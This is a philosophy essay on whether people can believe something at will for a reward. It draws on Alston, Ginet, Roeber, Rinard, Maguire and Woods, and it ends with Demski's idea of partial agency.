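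Danny Frederick would reject Booth's starting point. He claims that no evidence is ever decisive, so a person can normally doubt any belief she is aware of for no particular reason, and later dismiss the doubt and recover the belief. Brian Weatherson gives an everyday example. Mark sees a carton of orange juice in his fridge and concludes that there is juice. His student housemates often put empty cartons back, and he could have considered this before making up his mind. Both philosophers are right that people have some control over which possibilities they consider. But whether Mark ends up undecided depends on how likely an empty carton then seems to him. If he had just poured juice from the carton, he could not become undecided, however much someone paid him.

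Booth's argument is weaker in its claim about the conceptual arguments. The claim fits Williams's argument, but Hieronymi's account may explain both cases. To become undecided about whether the United States is independent, a person would have to see a settled question as open again, and an offer of money gives her no reason to think it is open. Two similar inabilities can also have different causes. Booth makes a psychological explanation more attractive, but a description of the mechanism would strengthen the case for it.

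### Why trying makes it harder

Munroe (2025), in *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, describes a possible mechanism, beginning with a comparison between belief, memory and perception. Anyone could earn a million dollars by imagining that she is ten feet tall, but nobody could earn it by believing this, even for a moment. Memory and perception have the same limit. A person can imagine playing billiards with Hume in 1733, but she cannot make herself seem to remember the game. She can imagine the words on a page wiggling, but she cannot make herself seem to see them move. An explanation based only on the nature of belief would not account for memory and perception.

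Munroe traces all of them to a sorting problem. Believing and imagining draw on the same concepts and much the same brain machinery, and a thought has no label marking it as a belief. Remembering and imagining an event overlap in the same way, as do seeing something and picturing it. People sometimes get the sorting wrong. For instance, they combine details from separate events into a single false memory, and experimenters can lead healthy people to mistake mental images for things they have seen.

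Sorting thoughts into beliefs and imaginings matters because beliefs guide inference and action. A woman who believed she was ten feet tall would duck under door frames, but she would not if she only imagined it. Munroe argues that thoughts work as beliefs by default, so a simple creature that could not monitor its own thoughts would act on whatever came into its head. In people, monitoring processes keep some thoughts in the imagination, and nobody controls these processes directly.

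The processes rely on several cues, including how vivid a thought is and how strongly it stirs the emotions. Munroe focuses on processing fluency, which is how easily a person seems to process a thought. The elements of a real memory entered the mind together, so recalling one tends to bring back the others. Similarly, a proposition comes to mind easily if a person already believes it or if it fits what she believes. An arbitrary proposition usually takes more effort, because she has to combine unconnected concepts while holding back what she takes to be true. Psychologists have repeatedly found that lying tends to take more mental effort than telling the truth. Ease is therefore a reasonable, though fallible, sign that a thought reflects what someone believes.

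Munroe connects ease with belief using a model of reasoning from the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson. In this model, a thought that comes easily usually brings a strong feeling of certainty, and it then works as a belief. The person stops looking for an answer and is ready to assert the one she has. If the thought feels uncertain, she keeps looking. In a well-known puzzle that shows the effect, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten because that answer comes to mind so readily that they don't check it.

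Suppose that Alston's reader tries to believe that the United States is a British colony. She has to hold the thought in mind while suppressing what she knows about American independence. The effort makes the thought feel uncertain, so she is still only imagining it. Trying harder makes it feel even less certain.

She might try to overrule the feeling by telling herself that she really does believe it. But that thought, too, will work as a belief only if it feels certain, and she has no more control over that feeling than over the original one. The same is true of any other thought she brings in as support.

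### How good is the evidence for this mechanism?

Munroe's evidence that people use ease as a cue to what they believe comes largely from an experiment that Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh published in 2015. Participants were first warned that some statements would be false, and rated how interesting they found 88 statements. They then judged 176 statements, some of which they had already seen, on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Finally, they answered 176 multiple-choice questions that tested their knowledge.

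Participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they had seen before, even when they knew the correct answer. People who read that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots tended to be more confident of this later, even if they could pick out "kilt" as the right answer in the final test. Munroe's interpretation is that seeing the sentence recently made it easier to process, and participants mistook this ease for a sign that they remembered the claim as a fact.

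The experiment supports the claim that ease can raise confidence. It does not test willed belief, since the participants were not trying to believe anything and had no reward for doing so. Munroe also needs the claim that the effort of trying to believe something lowers confidence in it enough to keep it from becoming a belief. A more direct test would pay people to believe various claims and measure whether they were better at believing the ones they had met many times before.

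Effort also cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may find it hard, yet she believes the answer. A novelist who has spent years with a character can imagine him effortlessly but does not believe he exists. Munroe could answer that ease is only one of several cues, and that the person multiplying reaches her answer by rules she already accepts. But then much of the explanation must rest on the other cues, and Munroe says least about how they combine.

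Munroe also considers the objection that the mechanism makes the barrier a psychological accident, whereas most philosophers who write about it have taken it to be a necessary truth. Munroe replies with an analogy from biology. On one definition, a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with others. It follows from this definition that different species, such as pigs and dogs, do not interbreed. But we can still ask why a particular egg and sperm fail to form an embryo, which no definition can explain.

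Similarly, perhaps nothing that a person adopted at will could properly count as a belief. But that would not explain why she cannot give herself a state that works just as a belief does, guiding her inferences and actions. This second question matters more for rewards, because few people would deny Alston's reader the $500,000,000 just because such a state did not meet the definition of a belief.

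### Why reward does not teach people to see what they want

Munroe's mechanism concerns a single deliberate attempt to believe, but reward might also work gradually. People tend to repeat whatever has turned out pleasantly, and it is pleasant to believe that one is rich. To some extent, people do drift towards pleasant beliefs over the years without ever deciding to hold them. But as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Valence & Beliefs*, nobody spends all day opening their wallet and expecting each time to find it full of cash.

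One hypothesis is that different signals train different parts of the brain. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains it in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, and he took the idea from a dialogue between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. If a woman travels to Lion Country and a lion mauls her, reinforcement learning should make her less likely to plan such trips.

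Now suppose she only sees a lion and has to run for her life, which is unpleasant. If the same kind of learning shaped her visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, it would weaken whatever led her to see the lion. She would learn not to see lions, and eventually one would eat her. Alexander infers that pleasure and pain train the parts of the brain that produce behaviour, but don't train the parts that perceive, or don't train them in the same way.

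Byrnes describes the division in terms of two learning signals. The brain's world model constantly predicts upcoming sensory input and changes when a prediction is wrong. The part of the brain that chooses actions learns from reward. When someone expects cash in her wallet and finds it empty, the mistaken prediction corrects her world model, however much she wanted the cash. The two signals resemble a language model's prediction loss and reward, except that in a language model both usually change the same parameters.

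If this is right, an offer of $500,000,000 can change what Alston's reader does, because the brain selects actions for the reward they promise. But she cannot believe for the money, because no action available to her changes her world model directly. That model changes only in response to what she goes on to perceive.

This remains a hypothesis. Alexander calls part of it speculative and asks his readers for research on which parts of the brain reward can train. He collected their answers in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, where several readers thought the lion example was mistaken. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, but being eaten by one is much worse, so a visual system that learned to maximise reward over the long run would learn to see lions. One reader, who signs as Fox, argued more formally that reinforcement learning compares the actions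 open to someone in her actual situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and she can choose correctly only if she knows the lion is there. Training by reward alone might therefore produce accurate vision.

Alexander replied with a case in which accuracy brings no later benefit. An investor checks the price of his Bitcoin every day but never plans to sell before he retires. A green up arrow makes him feel clever and rich, while a red down arrow makes him feel stupid and poor. Since he never acts on what he sees, misreading the arrow would do him no harm. If reward trained his vision, he should gradually come to see green arrows every day, but he doesn't.

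This is a good answer to the argument from long-run reward, but it does not establish that vision has a separate learning signal. Alexander mentions another possibility, that reward trains vision only at the level of broad principles. For the investor to see red arrows as green, his brain might have to change so much that he would see everything else worse. In that case he would keep seeing red arrows even if reward had trained his visual cortex from the start.

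Brain research might distinguish between these possibilities, but the evidence in the exchange is thin and comes mostly from one reader's comment. The comment concerns the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that helps people recognise objects, and dopamine, a signalling chemical that plays a large part in learning from reward. Dopamine activity usually rises when things go better than expected. The commenter writes that in around five places in the brain it can also surge when something bad happens, and that one of these places is closely connected to the inferotemporal cortex. He suggests that this region learns which parts of a scene to attend to, and that anything frightening or exciting counts as a success in that learning, so noticing the lion would be rewarding in itself.

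If he is right, the simplest version of the hypothesis is false, because something very like a reward helps train part of the visual system. A weaker version would survive, in which the signal that trains this region differs from the one that tracks whether life is going well, and so doesn't train people to overlook unwelcome sights. But the commenter describes his claim only as his current understanding, and other readers disputed it.

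Another reader, Gabriel, who has trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, doubts that the brain keeps truth and value so separate. He thinks people are most likely to attend to the thoughts for which the probability of being right times the value of being right is highest. On abstract questions, where people seldom get feedback that corrects their estimate of the probability, the value would usually dominate. He suggests experiments using emoji that people learn to associate with shocks or sweet drinks, which could test parts of this view, but he reports no results.

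Munroe's account gives another reason to take the hypothesis seriously. If reward could freely train the processes that monitor our thoughts, then each time a welcome thought happened to feel certain, the person would enjoy it, and welcome thoughts would become slightly more likely to feel certain. Over a lifetime, the sorting of beliefs from fantasies would break down. If Munroe is right about how this sorting works, something must protect it from reward, and a separate learning signal would do so.

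The protection is incomplete even on Byrnes's account. He thinks the brain treats its sense of whether something is good or bad as another piece of sensory information, and uses it when sorting things into categories. Someone who approves of religion but dislikes Scientology may not see Scientology as a religion. She didn't choose this opinion for a reward, but her feelings helped shape it.

Byrnes says that without any evidence, he could not will himself to believe sincerely that socialists are violent. But he grants that people can will themselves to believe it on very poor evidence, such as a vague memory of hearing someone say so. This is close to the power that Bennett gave the Credamites. Reward also trains people's choices about where to look and what to read, so it can still change their beliefs by changing the evidence they encounter.

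## When can people still come to believe what it pays to believe?

Alston asked his readers to believe something they knew to be false. Voluntarists usually look for exceptions in cases where the evidence leaves a question open. The best-known examples come from a 2001 paper by Carl Ginet.

In one of Ginet's examples, a juror named Sam must decide whether to believe a witness whose testimony would clear the defendant. The prosecutor has hinted that the witness lied. Sam considers believing the witness, believing the prosecutor and taking no view. He decides to believe the witness and votes to acquit. In another example, a poker player decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. Ginet also describes the driver who decides to believe that she locked her front door. She faintly remembers locking it, going back would be a great nuisance, and she doesn't want to worry for the whole trip.

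The driver comes closest to believing for a reward. Her peace of mind has no bearing on whether the door is locked, so it gives her only a practical reason to believe it is.

On Ginet's account, people decide to believe something by deciding to count on it. Rosell (2009), in *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism*, explains that for Ginet, counting on something means staking something on its being true and dismissing the possibility of losing that stake. A driver who counts on her door being locked stakes something by carrying on, since that is her best option only if the door is locked. She also dismisses the possibility that it isn't, and makes no plans for coming home to an unlocked house. A gambler who bets on heads stakes something too, but he isn't counting on heads, because he stays prepared for tails.

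Rosell replies, much as Alston would, that the driver accepts, but does not believe, that she locked the door. Practical reasons can justify a policy of treating the door as locked, and that policy explains everything she does.

A voluntarist may suspect that Rosell drew this distinction just to save involuntarism. If believing something only means being disposed to act as if it were true, then accepting it and believing it are the same. Rosell admits that the distinction cannot settle the matter alone. He adds that once someone recognises that her evidence shows something to be true, she already believes it and has nothing left to decide. But the driver's evidence doesn't show that the door is locked, so Rosell needs the stronger claim, which Ginet would deny, that nobody can believe more than their evidence permits.

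The driver's worry is a better test. If she only adopts a policy, she will presumably still feel that the door may be unlocked and keep worrying. If she does stop, she may now believe it is locked, or she may have stopped thinking about it. Ginet's description allows the second explanation, since he says that not preparing for a possibility means not thinking about it, or at least not considering what to do if it happens. People can often turn their thoughts to something else just by deciding to, so the driver may get the peace of mind she wanted without acquiring any belief at will.

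### Cases balanced between belief and doubt

Roeber's more careful argument starts from the fact that evidence can improve gradually. Someone walking towards a distant road sign sees only a blur at first, and should have no opinion about what it says. From two feet away, she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber thinks that somewhere in between, her evidence supports believing this and suspending judgment equally well. At that point, as he describes it, she finds "Exit 15" considerably more likely than not, but not so likely that she has to believe it. If she found it exactly as likely as not, most philosophers would tell her to suspend judgment.

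Roeber calls a case equipollent when a person thinks her evidence supports believing and suspending judgment equally well, feels compelled to do neither, and feels more drawn to each than to disbelief. In his main example, two friends have sat through all of Jones's murder trial. One thinks that Jones did it and the other isn't sure, but they agree that both attitudes are reasonable. The unsure friend is intellectually courageous, so he would rather risk an error than miss a truth. He decides to believe that Jones did it, and does so by thinking to himself that she did, with the aim of answering the question correctly.

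Roeber argues that the friend made this judgment at will and that the judgment was itself a belief, so the friend believed something at will. Shah and Velleman would deny that the judgment was a belief. They hold that judging is a mental act, which produces a belief only if the thought stays in the mind. Roeber prefers Timothy Williamson's view that a judgment is a belief in its conscious form, an inner counterpart of saying something aloud. A judgment may last only a moment, but Roeber thinks that some beliefs do too, for example when a soldier realises that he has stepped on a landmine just as it kills him.

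Roeber also denies that the friend merely accepts Jones's guilt. On one definition, accepting a claim means treating it as true while thinking that it might be false, and Roeber says the friend never thinks Jones might be innocent. This is doubtful, because a moment earlier the friend thought the evidence left room for doubt, and he has learned nothing since. Roeber has to assume that the doubt goes away when the friend makes his decision, which is much of what an involuntarist would dispute. Still, Roeber concludes only that involuntarists have not shown that judgments aren't beliefs, and he seems to be right about that.

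Kurt Sylvan objected to such arguments in 2016, saying that evidence never really supports two attitudes equally well. Someone might wrongly think that hers did and then believe at will, but Sylvan held that her belief would be irrational and that such a power would not be worth much. Roeber answers that his argument only requires a person to think that both attitudes are reasonable, and that a belief formed this way could still be rational. Suppose the evidence in fact required the friend to believe that Jones was guilty. If he willed himself to believe it, he would believe what he rationally should, and his mistake would have been to hesitate. Believing at will therefore need not be irrational, though it would be if the evidence required him to suspend judgment.

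Kieval argues in *Permission to believe is not permission to believe at will* that involuntarism can be true even if Sylvan is wrong and evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude. A person may be rationally permitted to hold either attitude without being able to choose between them.

Even if Roeber is right, his friend does not believe for a reward, because he is trying to get the answer right. *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis* (Nickel, 2010) defends a similar view and explicitly bases it on reasons that concern truth. Nickel imagines living for three years near some apparently disused railway tracks. One morning he hears a whistle and feels the vibration of a locomotive. He could conclude there is a train nearby, or suspend judgment and investigate. Nickel thinks both responses are reasonable and that either would be voluntary, partly because it would express his character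 as a trusting or a wary person. But nothing in the example suggests he could conclude there is a train because someone would pay him to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conor McHugh denies that beliefs are voluntary in the way actions are, but he argues that considerations other than evidence can motivate a belief when the evidence permits it without compelling it. If so, an offer of money might move Roeber's friend from having no opinion to believing that Jones is guilty. It could not make him believe that she is innocent, which he finds much less plausible. People could earn money this way only if the offer concerned one of the few questions on which their evidence permitted a belief without compelling it.

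### Beliefs that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling belief is one that comes true because someone holds it. In 2015, Rik Peels used such beliefs to argue that believing at will is possible. In his example, a scientist called Dr. Transparent can read minds with perfect reliability. He promises a visitor $10 if, within a minute, she comes to believe that she will receive $10. If she believes that she won't receive it, he won't pay. She knows all this, so she knows that she will be right whichever she believes.

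In Peels's example, the belief is about the payment itself. Alston's offer was different because paying his reader would not have made the United States a colony.

In a 2013 example from Andrew Reisner, a machine detects which number Alice believes will appear on a display. It then calculates the number to show, using a rule that Alice knows. If the number she believes will appear, *n*, is zero or more, the display shows *n*/2 + 1. If *n* is negative, it shows *n*/2 − 1.

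Suppose Alice believes that the number will be 10. The display would then show 10/2 + 1, which is 6. She can work this out, so she can't go on believing that it will be 10. If she switched to 6, the display would show 4. Believing 4 would produce 3, and believing 3 would produce 2.5. She can settle only on a number that the rule leaves unchanged. For numbers of zero or more, this means that *n* = *n*/2 + 1, so *n* = 2. For negative numbers, *n* = *n*/2 − 1, so *n* = −2. Each correction halves her distance from 2 if she starts at zero or above, or from −2 if she starts below zero.

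Alice cannot decide from her evidence which of the two answers to believe. She knows that 2 will appear if she believes it will, and that −2 will appear if she believes that instead. To work out which number is coming, she would first have to know which belief she will form, and she is still trying to settle that. An offer of $100 for believing that 2 will appear would give her a reason to prefer that belief. She could take the money without any loss of accuracy, since either belief would be true. Reisner thinks that either would even count as knowledge.

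Alice also avoids the difficulty that Williams described, because she could remember choosing her belief for the money and still regard it as true. David Velleman had already defended beliefs of this kind in 1989. He argued that rules about evidence exist to help people believe what is true, so there is no reason for those rules to forbid a belief that would be true as soon as someone formed it.

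Gregory Antill replied that Velleman and Peels overlook the difference between evidence that a person will end up with a true belief and evidence that a particular proposition is true. Normally, nobody can have the first kind without the second. To show that I would be right to believe that the solar system has eight planets, for example, I have to show that it has eight planets. But Alice has excellent evidence that her belief will be true, whichever stable answer she picks, and no evidence that 2 will appear. Nothing could show both that 2 will appear and that −2 will. If belief requires evidence for the proposition itself, Alice has no adequate basis for either answer.

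Cormick and Edelszten (2023), in *"Believing at will is possible"−or is it?*, think that Peels can answer Antill, because Peels never said that his visitor has evidence for both propositions, only that she may adopt either one safely. Their own objection concerns the moment when she starts to believe. Just beforehand, she knows that either belief would come true, and she holds neither. Peels says that she then forms one of them without gaining any new evidence. But if nothing in her view of the situation has changed, they ask, why does she believe it now? Repeating "I will get $10" in her head isn't believing it. If the repetition triggered the machine, she could then notice what she had done and expect to be paid, but she would have got the belief by doing something else first, so her control over it would be indirect.

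Their argument relies on the premise that anyone who believes something must think she has better evidence for it than for its opposite. Peels would reject this, because he designed his example as an exception to it. He could say that the only change is that the visitor now takes it that she will receive the money. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain how she gets herself to do this.

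Alice may not need to form the belief in one step. Suppose she first resolves to settle on 2, and trusts herself to do so. She now has some evidence that 2 will appear, and she can come to believe it in the ordinary way. This would be indirect control, but it might take only a second or two, and the $100 would still have determined which belief she ended up with.

No one has a machine like Dr. Transparent's, though Peels suggests that a trusting friend could serve the same purpose by paying anyone who sincerely reported the belief. Some philosophers think self-fulfilling beliefs are much more common than this suggests. Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* describes accounts on which a decision is itself a belief that the person's evidence does not constrain. On Velleman's version, a woman who decides to paint her fence on Saturday thereby comes to believe that she will paint it. If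 this is right, people form beliefs for practical reasons every day. A more conservative explanation is that she forms an intention, and then believes she will paint the fence because she usually does what she intends. On both accounts, the beliefs are about her own decisions and actions, so they would not help someone who wanted to believe in God.

### Why freedom to follow reasons does not help

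Matthias Steup and Sharon Ryan defend the freedom of belief without relying on unusual cases. Both are compatibilists, who think an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided it came about in the right way. On many compatibilist views, that means through a process that responds to reasons. Steup argues that most beliefs meet this condition. A juror who bases a verdict on the evidence, for example, would have reached a different verdict if the evidence had been different. Steup compares forming beliefs without deliberating to brushing one's teeth, which people do intentionally but without thinking about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he calls it "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to evidence does not.

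Peels objects that a person's beliefs might respond to reasons even if she couldn't influence them, for example by gathering more evidence. He thinks we wouldn't hold her responsible for what she believed. This is a reasonable objection to compatibilism as a theory of responsibility. But even if compatibilism survives the objection, it doesn't help Pascal's doubter, because the freedom Steup describes is the freedom to believe what the evidence supports. A juror whose verdict changed when someone offered her money would be responding less well to the evidence, so by this standard she would be less free.

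Ryan more or less concedes the point about money. She argues that someone who cannot believe, for any sum, that the sky is green may still disbelieve it freely, and she compares this person to a driver who could not run over a mother and child. She does not claim that money could change the person's mind. Roeber even counts Ryan as an involuntarist in his sense, because no intention causes the beliefs in her examples. In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl also explains control over belief in terms of responsiveness to reasons and, as his title indicates, gives up the claim that belief is voluntary.

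### Indirect routes

People who want a particular belief usually have to get it indirectly, and some methods are much faster and more reliable than others.

The quickest way to acquire a belief that pays is often to make it true. Feldman can change his belief about whether his office lights are on by walking to the switch and flipping it. This almost never fails because, as he notes, his beliefs about the lights match their actual state almost perfectly. The method works entirely through evidence, but only for facts that a person can control.

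People can change a much wider range of beliefs by choosing their sources and company. Byrnes explains that he could come to believe sincerely that socialists tend to be violent by searching for news stories about violent socialists, reading the first fifty, and not thinking too hard about what he was doing. A few evenings of reading might shift an opinion, whereas a new circle of friends or a regimen like Pascal's could take years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such projects are sometimes quite likely to succeed, but in other cases even the most sincerely committed people will probably fail.

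This method also works through evidence. All fifty stories may be accurate, but they mislead because of how the reader selected them. If she remembers how she selected them, she will realise she could have found fifty violent members of almost any large group, and she can discount what she has read. So the plan works only if she can avoid thinking about it, which may be difficult while she looks forward to a large reward.

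Directing attention can change a belief within seconds. Brian Weatherson describes Mark watching his football team, Geelong, who are eight goals behind with fifteen minutes left. His housemates invite him to the cinema, but he wants to stay in case Geelong come back. They make fun of him, he sees how unrealistic he is being, and he comes to believe that his team will lose. Mark has learned nothing new about the match and has only stopped taking one possibility seriously, so the method relies on, and is limited by, the evidence he already had. If Geelong had been one goal behind, he would probably have remained unsure even if he had tried to ignore the chance of a comeback.

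People don't fully control their attention either. Byrnes gives the example of a parent who keeps imagining an injury or an arrest after her child misses a curfew, although she would much rather think about something else. He believes her anxiety forces the subject on her, just as a bad itch makes it almost impossible to think about anything but the itch.

Not checking takes no time, but it is better at protecting a belief than at producing one. Byrnes points out that people learn from experience that thinking seriously about a good argument against their view may make them doubt it. If doubting would be unpleasant, or would lose them their friends' respect, they tend to avoid even reading the argument. This protects the belief reliably only as long as the evidence doesn't reach them some other way. Ginet's driver will find out about her door when she gets home, but someone with a comforting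 but mistaken opinion about a distant war may never find out.

People do all this without planning to, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Byrnes describes an engineer who tries to think of ways his new design might fail. A flaw would be embarrassing and mean a lot more work, so thinking about flaws is unpleasant and he stops at the first excuse. He ends up confident in the design, partly because he wanted it to work. But if a colleague asked why he trusted it, he would talk about the design, and he would probably be insulted if told that he believed in it for convenience. The convenience influenced his belief without ever being his reason for it. Byrnes's explanation is theoretical, but it fits the fact that many organisations have a separate team look for flaws in a plan. It also fits his observation that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since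 they would soon get wet, while many deceive themselves about politics, where being wrong rarely harms them directly.

### What could Alston's money buy?

Alston's offer of $500,000,000 would have been more likely to work for other propositions. A reader could have earned the money for believing that a nearby lamp was on by turning it on. She could also have earned it for believing that she would paint her fence on Saturday, by deciding to paint it. If McHugh is right about what can motivate belief, the money might have moved her from having no opinion to believing that a defendant was guilty, after a trial as close as Jones's. And a year of one-sided reading might have been enough to make her believe that a foreign government was corrupt, especially since nothing in her daily life would probably have corrected her.

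None of these methods would help her believe that the United States is still a British colony. She can't make it one, and believing it wouldn't make it true. The evidence is nowhere near balanced, and she could hardly avoid it for long, because elections and tax bills would remind her who governs the country.

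## What does the inability protect, and would a mind able to remove it do so?

Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to suppose that the will could act directly on what people hold to be true. If it could, he wrote, "we would constantly form for ourselves chimeras of a happy condition" and always believe in them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, the inability to believe at will keeps people from believing whatever they wish were true.

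That is probably too strong. Rinard (2017) points out in *No Exception for Belief* that what a person wishes were true is often not what it would be good for her to believe. Rinard wishes that she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be very bad for her. Someone who could choose her beliefs, and who thought about the consequences, would not choose that one. So how many chimeras she formed would depend on what she considered when choosing.

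### A bridge and a pill

Suppose a walker comes to an old bridge and has a credence of 0.6 that it will hold. If she crosses, she gains 10 if the bridge holds and loses 100 if it falls. Turning back is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so she should turn back. For any credence *p*, the expected value of crossing is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

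Someone now offers her a pill that will set her credence to 0.95 without changing the bridge. Feeling sure that the bridge is safe would give her comfort worth 5. If she counts only the comfort, she takes the pill. But 0.95 is above 0.91, so after taking it she will cross. If she foresees this, she values the pill at 5 − 34 = −29 and refuses it.

Foresight helps her only if she values the crossing by her present credence. If she uses the credence she would have after taking the pill, crossing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which makes the pill look like a gain of 9.5. Once she had taken it, she would also turn down a free antidote that could undo the mistake, because by her new credence she would be giving up both the comfort and a worthwhile crossing.

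A larger reward changes her answer. If she gets a prize of 50 instead of the comfort, the pill is worth 50 − 34 = 16, and she takes it knowing that it will send her onto a bridge with a 40% chance of falling. If the bridge is on a road she will never take, no decision depends on her credence, and the comfort, worth 5, is enough to make her take the pill. Foresight therefore protects the accuracy of her beliefs only where she would lose more by acting on an error than she gains from the belief. The barrier protects it whatever the reward, so a walker with the barrier stays at 0.6 whether someone offers her 5, 50 or Alston's $500,000,000.

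Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, describe a similar pair of cases. In the first, you must cut one of two wires. Your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one will blow up the building, and someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. The money is a reason to give up the belief, but avoiding the explosion is a much stronger reason to keep it. In the second case, you can't affect which wire gets cut, and someone will blow up the building if and only if you have the correct belief about the green wire. Maguire and Woods think you have more reason not to have that belief than to have it.

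Foresight can also be mistaken. Suppose the walker isn't sure whether her route will take her to the bridge. The pill is worth taking for its comfort only if the chance of her reaching the bridge is below 5/34, or about 15%. If she puts the chance at 10%, she expects to gain 1.6 by taking the pill, but if the chance is really 50%, she loses 12 on average. With the barrier in place, she doesn't have to make this calculation.

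Other people may also act on what she believes. If a friend trusts her word and crosses beside her, the expected loss rises to 68, and a prize of 50 no longer covers it. But she will refuse the prize only if she thinks of her friend and cares what happens to him.

The barrier also gives people some protection against threats. John Locke used it in an argument for religious toleration, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that since people cannot believe on command, a ruler who punishes them for their religious beliefs demands something they cannot give. The ruler can still force them to go to church. If people could believe at will, a severe enough punishment would change their minds, just as a prize of 50 changes the walker's credence, and rulers who knew this would have more reason to punish.

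### When the barrier does harm

The inability to believe for a reward holds regardless of the stakes, so it will sometimes do more harm than good. In Maguire and Woods's second case, a person with this inability can't help believing what her evidence shows about the green wire, and the building explodes as a result.

Rinard gives more ordinary examples. A patient with a potentially fatal illness knows that she is more likely to survive if she believes she will, but her evidence is mixed. An athlete knows that she will perform better if she is confident of winning. If neither can believe more than her evidence supports, the athlete may lose a race and the patient may die because of it.

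Optimism can also do harm, even to the patient. Maguire and Woods observe that if her recovery is very unlikely, a small improvement in her chances is only a weak reason to believe she will recover. She might do better to accept that she is dying and spend the time with the people she loves. Like the walker, she has to consider how she would act if she held the belief.

Philosophers disagree about whether benefits like these can ever justify a belief. In 1877 W. K. Clifford claimed that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. William James replied in 1896 that believing without enough evidence is sometimes a risk worth taking. Evidentialists now hold, roughly, that only evidence can make a belief rational, while pragmatists hold that practical reasons can too, or even that practical reasons are what ultimately matter.

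Rinard defends a pragmatist principle she calls Equal Treatment, which holds that whatever determines whether it is rational to wear a raincoat or mow the lawn also determines whether it is rational to hold a belief. She imagines someone with a machine that has three buttons. One takes her to a rainforest in Costa Rica, another plays a favourite CD, and the third instantly makes her believe in an afterlife, against her evidence. This person has read that all three are strongly correlated with happiness. If expected value makes it rational for her to be in the rainforest, then on Rinard's principle it can also make it rational for her to believe in the afterlife.

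Rinard argues that evidence usually matters so much because true beliefs are usually useful. People who want to feed their children well or buy a sound house do better if they know which foods are nutritious and what a crack in the basement means. But she compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who stays in key even when a tyrant threatens to torture him for it. By this comparison, a person who can't believe for a reward is like a singer who can't sing out of key, which usually does no harm.

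Maguire and Woods compare belief to chess. A passer-by threatens to punch a player on the nose if she moves her knight to a strong square. The rules and strategy of chess don't cover how to weigh the punch against the position. But she can weigh the pain against how much the move would help her to win and how much winning matters. In a world championship she should take the punch if the move is much better than any other, but in a casual game with a friend she shouldn't. They argue that, similarly, evidence alone determines which belief is correct, while practical reasons determine whether a person ought to have the correct belief. Their account implies that in the bridge case 0.6 is still the correct credence, even when the prize of 50 means that the walker ought to have a different one.

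An evidentialist can reply that the prize is a reason to take the pill, or to want the belief, but not to believe that the bridge will hold. As Maguire and Woods explain, Selim Berker supports this reply by comparing what happens when reasons of each kind are equally balanced. A walker with equally good practical reasons to go left and to go right may do either. But if she has equally good evidence that the bridge will hold and that it will fall, she has to suspend judgment. Berker thinks the best explanation is that practical reasons support activities connected with belief, such as taking the pill, but never belief itself.

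Thomas Kelly gave another argument for evidentialism. He held that whether a belief is rational depends on what the person bases it on. He also held, much as Hieronymi did, that nobody can base a belief on its benefits.

Rinard answers Kelly with cases in which people seem to base beliefs directly on benefits. Some religious people say they believe because it gives their lives meaning. The philosopher Roger White recalls worrying as a small child about monsters under his bed, until he chose to believe there were none because that would make his life easier. Rinard's earlier paper *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) argues that recent evidentialists set such strict conditions for genuine reasons that they would rule out practical reasons for action as well. That is a serious problem for them, since everyone in this dispute accepts that practical reasons for action exist. The examples are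 less persuasive. White may have stopped thinking about monsters, as Ginet's driver may have stopped thinking about her front door.

Rinard also claims her view is simpler, because evidentialists need a special rule for belief. *Evidentialism doesn't make an exception for belief* (2021) rejects this and argues that evidentialism fits naturally into a unified theory.

Some of the disagreement is about what to call "rational". *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) lists Maguire and Woods among the most thoroughgoing pragmatists. Thorstad, in *Against the newer evidentialists*, treats their view as a version of evidentialism because it keeps a separate, evidence-based standard for belief.

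Both sides can accept that the barrier does harm. An evidentialist can agree that the patient would be wise to take a pill that made her confident, and still insist that her confidence would be irrational. Someone deciding whether to keep the barrier could therefore hold either view and recognize that removing it would sometimes be beneficial.

### Would the restraint last?

A person might have good reason to remove the barrier if she could. With perfect foresight, she could hardly lose by owning Rinard's machine, since she could always leave the third button alone, though having the machine might attract the kind of threats Locke had in mind. But someone who knew she was easily swayed by comfort might prefer not to own it.

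Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general question about restraint in *Partial Agency* (2019). When a person's beliefs don't match the world, she could in principle change either one. For example, a forecaster who has predicted that a shop will close can revise her forecast or make the shop close. Someone who wants accurate beliefs is supposed to change only the beliefs. With desires, people are supposed to change the world instead, so a hungry person looks for food rather than trying to stop wanting it.

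Demski calls this partial agency. A partial agent pursues a result through only some of the channels open to it, whereas a full agent would use them all. He does not discuss believing for a reward, but people's inability to do it fits his description, because they use their beliefs to get what they want but do not directly change them for that purpose.

Demski is puzzled about how such restraint could arise or last. Evolution, markets and machine learning all select for whatever scores well. A selection process that rewards success through only some channels seems unable to detect an agent's use of the others, and so unable to prevent it. An agent that used every channel should then do better than its restrained competitors and eventually replace them. For this reason, Demski used to assume that agents would tend towards full agency and that attempts to restrain them would probably fail.

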